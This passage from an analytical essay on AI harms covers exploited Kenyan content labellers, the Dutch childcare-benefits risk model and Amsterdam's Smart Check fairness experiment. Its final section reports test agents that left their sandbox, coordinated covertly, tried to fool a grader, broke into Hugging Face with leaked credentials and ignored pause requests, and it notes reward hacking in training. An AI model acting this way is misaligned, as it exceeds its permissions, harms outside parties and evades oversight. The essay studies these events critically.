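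Workers have also organised. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on products from Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a moderators' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. The union later helped trace the hidden chains of subcontractors between workers and clients. Naftali Wambalo, a petitioner in the older case, co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement. He accuses Meta of ending the glasses contract to punish workers for speaking out. Mutemi now heads the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the lab called for compensation, investigations and stricter outsourcing rules in November.

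There is little sign that pay has improved. In September 2026 Odongo reported workers' claims that they earned about 21,000 shillings a month, the basic salary Perrigo found for junior labellers in 2021. But the article mixes claims from two lawsuits, so the figure may be old. Court papers in the moderators' case put their pay at $2.20 an hour, against $18 to $20 for moderators in Europe and the United States.

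### How the workers' dependence arises

On the domination view, explaining these events means explaining why people accept such work and why those who object so often lose it. The first reason is that jobs are scarce. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where unemployment was around 50 per cent. One moderator told the court that on his first day he watched militants make five bound men dig their own graves before killing them. He carried on because he did not want to lose a job he had just started.

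Secrecy makes it hard for workers to use what they know. Muthoni reports that Sama's exit form bound some of them to silence for five years. So applicants cannot easily learn from former staff what the job involves, and some moderators could not tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. After the story about the glasses, Sama told staff to refer journalists to a manager and say nothing.

Workers who complain anyway risk dismissal. One of the 30 claimants says that when he protested about the sexual material, he was given another secrecy agreement to sign, and that Sama later declared his position redundant. Kenyan law does restrain employers. In 2023 a court told Sama to stop redundancies and keep paying the moderators, and *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) describes a further limit. "Dismissal at will" therefore overstates what the law allows,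 but it is closer to the truth in practice, because a worker who wins after four years in court may have gone unpaid throughout.

Courts have even less power over a buyer that can move the work to another country. Meta's moderation moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, according to SOMO's *Kenya*, a study of corporate lobbying. In December 2024 President William Ruto said at a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of its legal troubles. He promised Sama's representative that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". A bill then before Parliament would make outsourcing firms liable for their employees' claims, so that workers could sue Sama but not Meta. Meta denies lobbying for it. The Senate approved the bill, and in September 2025, 35 tech workers asked a court to stop the National Assembly from considering it.

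Mutemi told SOMO that governments "are now scared because they have seen what Meta did in Kenya". If she is right, the threat to leave weakens governments, which Pettit relies on to check private power. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, similarly argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect taken Meta's side.

### Why a kinder employer would not be enough

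Pettit's three conditions fit Sama fairly closely. Sama can change a worker's targets, shifts and tasks, or end the job. This power affects choices such as whether to refuse a video, join a union or talk to a reporter. It is arbitrary to the extent that nobody can make Sama justify a decision in time to help the worker.

Sama is a good test of the idea that kindness does not end domination, because its founders created it in 2008 as a social enterprise and it markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. In February 2022 it cancelled its work for OpenAI after a request for images that included illegal categories, which OpenAI put down to a miscommunication. Managers told the labellers that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again, and four employees said managers had also given bad publicity as a reason. One worker recalled the labellers replying that "for us, it was a way to provide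 for our families". Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

Even if Sama's real motive was concern for the workers, it still decided on their behalf, and they could neither overrule the decision nor bargain over what they would do next. A kinder employer might have offered counselling and a month's pay. That would have been an improvement, but the workers would still have depended on the employer's goodwill. To end the domination, they would need something they could enforce, such as a union contract that let them refuse harmful material without losing income.

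Meta less clearly dominates anyone by ending a contract, since a customer who changes bakeries does not dominate the baker. But a baker has many customers, while a few American companies buy much of the work that Kenya's outsourcing firms sell. This is far from the competitive market in which Pettit and Lovett find no domination. More than a thousand people lost their jobs because of Meta's decision, and Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed". Sama's position also fits Roberts's account, since a contractor that pays much more or refuses grim work may lose the contract to a cheaper one. A law that binds only Sama would leave this pressure in place. Making clients liable would put responsibility on the firm with the money, but unless neighbouring countries did the same, the client could still move the work to one of them.

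### Local wages and local alternatives

The industry replies that critics should compare these wages with others in Nairobi, and that the jobs are better than other available work. Sama claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The workers who labelled the smart-glasses footage also told the Swedish reporters that the job paid better than most alternatives.

This reply is partly right. A rate of $2.20 buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, so the eightfold pay gap with American moderators overstates the difference in living standards. The events of 2022 also show that a client or contractor can hurt workers by withdrawing, and a boycott could do the same. People who want to help the labellers should be wary of remedies that simply abolish the jobs.

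The reply is a weak defence of the terms, though. An exchange can benefit both sides and still divide the gains very unfairly. Local wages explain why the company could pay so little under the OpenAI contracts, but they do not show that it could not have paid more. The comparison with receptionists is awkward for Sama too, because receptionists do not spend nine hours reading about child abuse. The argument from poor alternatives also partly supports the domination view. A worker with worse options loses more if she is dismissed, so the threat of dismissal gives her employer more power over her.

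### A safety measure built on this labour

OpenAI used the Kenyan workers' labels to build a filter for toxic text. Users of ChatGPT, some of them children, saw less abuse because these workers had read a great deal of it. An engineer could test the filter by counting how much toxic text it missed and how much harmless text it blocked. The filter might be a complete success by this test, but its score would be the same whether the labellers earned $1.32 an hour or $30, and whether or not they could sleep.

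Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that efforts to understand AI focus largely on model outcomes and users' experiences, and often miss the supply chain. They list dispersed responsibility among the harms that supply chains can add. OpenAI, for example, said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision, but Sama worked within a rate that OpenAI had agreed to. Some records of AI harm do cover more than the model. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes the 2026 layoffs at Sama in an automatically written entry, *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026).

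The distinct-risk view explains very little about this case. The detector worked as OpenAI intended, nobody lost control of it, and no hidden goal made anyone ill. People who fear extinction from AI can condemn the workers' treatment too, but their theory of AI risk doesn't explain why it was wrong. Doubling the pay would have cost OpenAI about the price of a used car, so they can't easily excuse the treatment as necessary for safety either.

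The domination view does not explain everything either. If workers owned Sama and set their own hours, someone would still have to read the passages and could still have nightmares. A fairer distribution of power would change who did this work, for how long, with what care and at what wage, and it might lead a company to collect fewer examples. The injury depended on both the material and the unequal power that exposed these particular people to so much of it.

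The workers' conditions should matter even to people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. Moderators for Facebook had 70 seconds for each decision, later cut to 50, and such haste produces errors. One OpenAI labeller asked how to classify a rape scene in which the victim later seemed to consent, and the documents Perrigo saw contained no answer. Developers who rely on human judgement to shape a system's behaviour have reason to give these workers time and guidance. They also have reason to oppose the secrecy agreements, because a clause that stops a labeller from describing abusive footage could also stop her from reporting that a system had begun to behave dangerously.

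## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

In the Netherlands, tax officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and an algorithm helped them decide whom to check. A worker who distrusts her employer can at least look for another one, but people who claim benefits have only one state to deal with, and it can demand the money back.

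Dutch parents pay for childcare and the government refunds part of the cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the poorest families can get back 96 per cent and the richest 33.3 per cent. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, paid in advance and reclaimed any excess later. From 2011 it focused increasingly on combating fraud, partly because of political choices. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and pocketed benefits claimed in their names.

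### How the model chose claims

In 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model". The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reconstructed how it worked in a July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. In another account, the tax authority said they in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the next highest. A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents, but it was not a finding of fraud. The officials checking an application could not see which indicators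 had produced its score.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being foreign raised the score, though not by enough to trigger a check on its own. A foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, which none of the indicators measured. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. The finance minister later explained that the indicator came from the findings of earlier checks, and admitted that it had no proper objective basis. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, identified a second indicator linked to nationality, the "age" of a person's citizen service number. Recent immigrants presumably tend to have newer numbers. According to a study published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, this indicator also had a discriminatory effect, and the people selected were often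 single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining the model had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had decided it was unjust. Officials kept searching their databases by nationality in fraud investigations and formally stopped only in June 2019.

### What the law, the officials and the courts did

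Many of those searches had little to do with the model. A special team, also set up in 2013, looked for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. The tax authority said this team sometimes looked up the model's scores but did not use them to choose its cases. In January 2014, after a tip about the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, officials retrieved the data of all 6,047 childcare claimants with Ghanaian nationality. The person who passed on the tip suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were cheating. The search found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

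The repayment demands ruined families. The tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €10,000 in a year, and each pays the nursery €100 too little. At the rates Amnesty gives, the poorest family would owe €9,600 and the richest €3,330. Even without an algorithm, the rules made the same mistake cost the poorest family almost three times as much.

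Officials added rules of their own. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the threshold's only purpose was to process thousands of requests faster. Officials also consistently refused to tell parents which document was missing or what they had got wrong. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, and mistaken accusations helped it meet that target as much as correct ones. A government advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them.

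The courts should have stopped this, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment. It then ruled that the same statute allowed the tax authority to reclaim a proportionate amount, so some of the harshness had come from how officials and judges read the law rather than from its text. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month.

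A single family could easily face demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some parents lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The government has officially recognised about 42,000 parents as victims. In early 2026 it told the Dutch parliament that it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress by the end of 2025. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, with an average of about €40,400, and the total had reached about €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but the process is slow. In a 2025 debate in the Dutch senate, one speaker said that only 1,913 of these further claims had closed, and that some people had waited over two years for an answer to their objections.

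The regulator's fine was much smaller. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing second nationalities, using the indicator and searching by nationality. That is about €65 for each recognised parent, and one part of the state was fining another.

### Would a repaired model have been enough?

On the domination view, a fairer model would have left most of the injustice in place, because the state could still have demanded full repayment without explanation. For a year after the model stopped using the nationality indicator, parents who made a small mistake still had to repay everything. What helped them was a change in how the courts read the law, along with pressure from parliament. This is only a partial test of the view, because the other indicator may have continued to single out foreigners.

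If the government had instead kept the biased model but made the law lenient, foreign parents would have waited longer for their money and sent in more paperwork than Dutch parents. That would have been discrimination, and a court should have stopped it, but it would not have bankrupted many people. The model influenced who suffered, while the law and the officials largely determined how much. Amnesty International similarly calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

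Officials also suspected foreigners before they built that suspicion into the model. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, notes that the 2019 advisory report already described institutional bias. This is strong evidence for the domination view's account of the cause.

The case fits less well with Pettit's remedy of legal safeguards, because the parents already had a statute, a right of appeal, a regulator and an ombudsman, who in 2017 criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. Their appeals failed for years because the judges shared the officials' reading of the law. When the regulator asked about nationality in 2017, the tax authority wrongly replied that it did not use this information to select people for checks. Institutions reduce domination only if they are independent and well informed enough to contradict the powerful.

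### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to do better with Smart Check, an algorithm it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined several versions of it, with the city's cooperation. Their story appeared as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

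Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit them at home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more real errors among them. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

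The design avoided many of the tax authority's mistakes. Smart Check used a model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can indirectly reveal ethnicity. An official reviewed the application of anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, a second official would then carry out any investigation and a third would make the decision.

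But the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had treated a group unfairly in those investigations, the model could learn to do the same, even without data on anyone's nationality.

### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared several definitions of fairness, using figures for the city's first model. In the table, a wrong flag means the person did not need investigating.

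| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who did not need investigating did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

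Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. Both results are correct, and a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two groups each contain 100 applicants, with 60 faulty applications in the first group and 40 in the second. A model catches three quarters of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags one quarter of the sound ones. In the first group it makes 45 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 18 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second it makes 30 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, so 33 per cent are wrong. The model wrongly flags the same share of sound applications in both groups, yet its flags are much less reliable in the second. When groups differ in their true rate of errors, correcting one of these gaps generally widens another.

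The city had to choose a standard, and it chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This choice is humane because it starts from what happens to people who have done nothing wrong. Its weakness is that a city could also meet the standard by wrongly investigating more people from the group that had previously been affected less.

### The correction and the pilot

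The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. They were also biased, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than foreigners.

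The data scientists then corrected the model by reweighting its training examples. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap on the city's chosen measure. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, as had the disadvantage to full-time parents.

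In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

Smart Check flagged too many people because more than half of its training examples had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would probably have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though with so few applications some of it may have been chance. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023.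 The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better judgement than a staff member's among its advantages.

### The people who said no

The city had consulted welfare recipients through its Participation Council, a committee of 15 recipients, advocates and others, which first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But after three meetings it still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate, but the city continued with the project.

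The group's argument did not depend on the model being biased, and De Koning's view that there was "too much emotion" in the group undersells it. When reporters asked one member, Anke van der Vliet, about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said it existed. She and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with prices, fewer demands for documents and less distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Such an algorithm could use much the same data and skills to help claimants.

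The council representing welfare recipients could change the list of variables but not the decision to build the system, and even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. In Pettit's terms, recipients could voice objections but could not check the city's power. Even a perfectly fair Smart Check would have left investigators free to visit recipients at home, although they would have visited fewer innocent people. That reduction would have been worthwhile, and critics who dismiss technical fixes too quickly tend to forget it.

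Smart Check is therefore not a clean test of the domination view, because the attempt to make the model fair did not meet its own goals. It does show that switching off an algorithm can change little. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city also had limited room for reform. A spokesperson said the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

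Most remedies now proposed concern the algorithm. Amnesty International (2026) assessed government risk profiling in several countries, including Denmark and France, and found that it had led to human rights violations in many cases. Amnesty International USA announced the findings with a call for a ban. A ban would be clearer than an endless argument over measures, but it would have left Amsterdam roughly where it is now. Giving claimants a right of appeal is closer to what Pettit recommends. But in a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. Their wariness may be justified, since the Dutch parents also had a right of appeal.

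### What the software changed

People who think only about extinction would have had almost nothing to offer these parents. The tax authority used a simple scoring model that no one lost control of, and a pause on training more powerful AI would not have returned any of the parents' money. The closest thing to misalignment was in the tax office itself, which used a target for money recovered as a proxy for catching fraud.

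A general account of domination also leaves out what the software added. In 1984 a Dutch welfare official secretly watched his neighbour Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, and noted a male friend's visits. The welfare office cut off her benefits, and she took it to court and won. Officials already had this power over claimants without computers, but Grumböck could find out what she was accused of and dispute it. In the childcare benefits scandal, an official using the risk model could not have told a parent why it had selected her, even if he had wanted to. Secrecy and bad faith caused much of the damage in the scandal, but this inability to explain the selection came from the software.

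A discriminatory indicator can also harm more people than a prejudiced official can, because it affects every application the model scores, not just the files one person handles. The Dutch scheme served about 583,000 households. Centralisation also makes some repairs easier, since the tax authority could remove nationality from the model everywhere at once but could not do the same with prejudice across a whole department.

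Automated selection can also go wrong in ways that nobody's interests explain. No one in Amsterdam gained when Smart Check began to flag too many Dutch people and women. The model had passed its tests but behaved differently on new cases, much as the coin-collecting agent did. A fairer relationship between the city and its claimants would not have prevented that error, though it might have given claimants the power to stop the pilot before it affected them.

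## The OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, whereas Amsterdam's model made its mistakes on applications that officials had given it to score. The incident is a more serious test of the distinct-risk view than the agent that missed the coin, because this time there was a victim.

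### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and told they would fail if they took another route. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

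The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Many agents had no honest way to pass. ExploitGym's developers had included impossible tasks by mistake, and they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. About 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

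On 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared service for installing software. By 13 July, according to METR, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figure of more than 17,000 in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a count of recorded events, not agents.

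Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and hoped that material on Hugging Face would show how it worked. They used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private collections of code. OpenAI's version of the test never made the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

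The harm was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face also found that the only customer content accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the intrusion to the police. Other agents later gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

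Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, using its own AI tools, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The investigation that led to OpenAI's agents did not begin until 19 July, when an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted it. OpenAI staff connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the company disclosed the connection the next day.

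### The argument from misaligned goals

The best-known argument for the distinct-risk view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and writers who followed him. It has four steps.

1. Ability does not guarantee good ends. A system can become very capable without coming to want what people want.
2. Training can instil ends that nobody intended.
3. Most ends give a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because it can achieve more if it keeps running and has more to work with.
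4. A capable enough system with such ends could succeed, even against people who were trying to stop it.

The incident supports the first step. Several agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part in it. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another stopped because of the possible harm, but when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as if someone in charge had given permission. These agents could state the rule and had the skill to break it. Others refused, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

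There is good evidence for the second step too. OpenAI's staff reviewed the training records and found that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI wanted agents to do the tasks properly, but it rewarded them for passing results. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Another had to make a post on a website show a particular time, although the website gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

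This explanation depends largely on OpenAI's word, because METR agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed". The company points out that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, so developers cannot simply train agents never to take one.

The unintended goal may also have depended heavily on the models' setup. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A goal that mostly disappears under different instructions is not the fixed, secret purpose that some versions of the argument describe, but it was enough to cause a break-in when the ChatGPT instructions were missing.

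The incident only partly supports step three. The agents gathered resources, including credentials, access and information that might be useful later, and some stopped reasoning about their own tasks. "We've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one wrote. But these agents were taking a hacking test, where the goal is to gain access, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if asked to plan a holiday.

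There is little sign that the agents tried to stay switched on. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, pressing those that had little budget left. When Hugging Face shut the intruders out, some of those still running noticed that their credentials had stopped working and waited. A defender of the argument could reply that it predicts loyalty to the goal, not to the individual copy, and that an agent that sacrifices itself so that others can pass is still serving the goal. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the prediction about shutdown harder to test. The investigators did not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

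The incident does not establish the fourth step. The agents defeated the security of two technology companies, and by pooling their discoveries they did things that METR doubts any one of them could have done alone. They also got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Hugging Face removed them within days. In Stix and colleagues' terms, this was much closer to a deviation than to strict loss of control, though it was not easy to contain. OpenAI had cleared out an earlier message board on 5 and 6 July, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

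OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so does one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It was certainly a warning about the security of AI tests. Whether it was also a warning of human extinction depends on how much further such abilities grow and whether people's defences keep up, and a break-in that people stopped cannot settle either question.

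### Does a language model have goals?

Richard Seymour rejects the vocabulary of the whole argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which also attributes the industry's warnings to their commercial usefulness. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that has no inner life and runs only when someone uses it. In his view, researchers may speak of a model's goals because this predicts its behaviour well in the circumstances they have tested, but such a "goal" is only a name for a regular output. Seymour complains that people who believe in the danger start with goals in this modest sense and then treat them as real causes, which can produce further goals such as self-preservation.

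One reply is that a system can behave harmfully without having an inner life. If a thermostat sticks and the boiler overheats, the owner can turn the boiler off without deciding whether the thermostat intended harm. Similarly, Hugging Face's staff locked out their intruder without having to settle what it was first. Marcus Arvan's Pac-Man ghosts illustrate the same point.

This does not answer Seymour's claim about causes. But an agent works in many steps, and the text it writes at one step becomes part of what the model processes at the next. If it writes that it needs login details, those words help cause the search that follows. The subgoal may be only a line of text, but it is a cause in the ordinary sense, just as "eggs" on a shopping list can cause somebody to buy eggs. The model does nothing between uses, but this mattered little because the notes remained. The agent that started the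 main message board passed its findings to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

Seymour is more convincing about prediction. If a goal is a pattern researchers have observed in tests, they cannot assume it will persist in a far more capable system, and the last two steps of the argument depend on an assumption like that. Talk of goals can also make many agents sound like a single schemer, although some copies of the same model joined the attack, some refused, and some argued about tactics.

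Claims about the agents' motives need care for another reason. The statement that they "hoped" to learn about the grader summarises what they wrote while they worked, which may not fully explain what they did. METR's three investigators had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. The findings about broken servers and copied files do not depend on any of this, but the more colourful accounts of the agents' reasoning do.

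### Who decided how closely to watch

The domination view can help explain this incident without denying that the agents were dangerous. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), treats existential risks from AI as real and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. On this reading, the company built hundreds of persistent hackers and then hardly watched them because it was in a commercial race, where a company that stops to investigate every oddity falls behind one that does not.

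The supervision was thin. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

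OpenAI already had software that could read models' written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

There is less evidence that racing caused these lapses than that they happened. In its accounts, OpenAI blames technical faults, missing safeguards and warnings that did not reach the right people, and does not mention competition. Staff may simply have underestimated what the agents could do. Showing that commercial pressure was decisive would take something like a memo in which a manager refused to monitor the tests because it would cause delay. Still, OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and says that making the training safer came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company with rivals has an obvious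 reason to put off such work until something goes wrong. William Clare Roberts finds this pressure in all capitalist competition, and it would affect even conscientious managers.

The domination view also has an argument that does not depend on racing. OpenAI alone decided how much risk its tests would impose on outsiders, and Hugging Face, which had no say, paid for part of the clean-up. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, by contrast, could switch off safeguards for its own experiment.

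The inquiry also relied on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI invited the investigators in, chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from what they published. Their remit did not cover how well its safeguards worked. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate. It praises OpenAI's openness and says the company was generous with records and staff time. But it also admits that, while drafting and editing, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. This resembles the position Pettit describes, of people who must consider how the powerful will take their words. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had this worry, because access would not depend on an invitation.

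### A public laboratory without a deadline

A laboratory owned by a democratic state, with no product to sell and no rival to beat, would probably face the same technical problem. If it trained agents on a huge number of tasks and rewarded them for passing, some of the tasks would be faulty and some agents would learn to pass without doing them as intended. The problem is also older than the present race between AI companies. About a decade ago, when OpenAI was a small non-profit, it described a program that nobody expected to make money from. The program was meant to win a boat race in a video game, but it learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing the course.

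Agents from other companies have behaved in similar ways. METR notes that they too have set up improvised message boards, and it cites a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. This makes it less likely that the fault was unique to OpenAI, but it does not show what publicly trained agents would do, since companies trained these agents too.

The public laboratory would have time to remove impossible tasks, reward agents for saying that they were stuck, and find out what the notes from May meant before training the next model. It might decide that it did not need such persistent agents, or that it should not launch tens of thousands of them at once. Any of these decisions could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, even if the agents still had some tendency to cheat. OpenAI now plans to take several of these steps, which suggests that private ownership does not rule them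 out, though they became urgent only after the break-in.

Public ownership would not guarantee that anyone used the time well. The Dutch tax authority had no competitors, yet it still gave its regulator a wrong answer about nationality. A state laboratory might also hurry because another state had a laboratory. The benefit would come from oversight by people outside the laboratory who could learn of a warning and had the authority to stop the work. A private company could be subject to the same oversight. The overseers would still need to know what to look for. OpenAI's staff found much of the cheating in their training records only after they had used hindsight to improve their monitors.

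### The pause and the warnings from inside

OpenAI's pause covered reward-based training of the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while staff used smaller runs and tests to look for evidence that the models would behave. This complicates the account of AI companies racing each other, since OpenAI accepted a delay despite having rivals. But the company chose to pause and would decide for itself when the evidence was good enough to resume.

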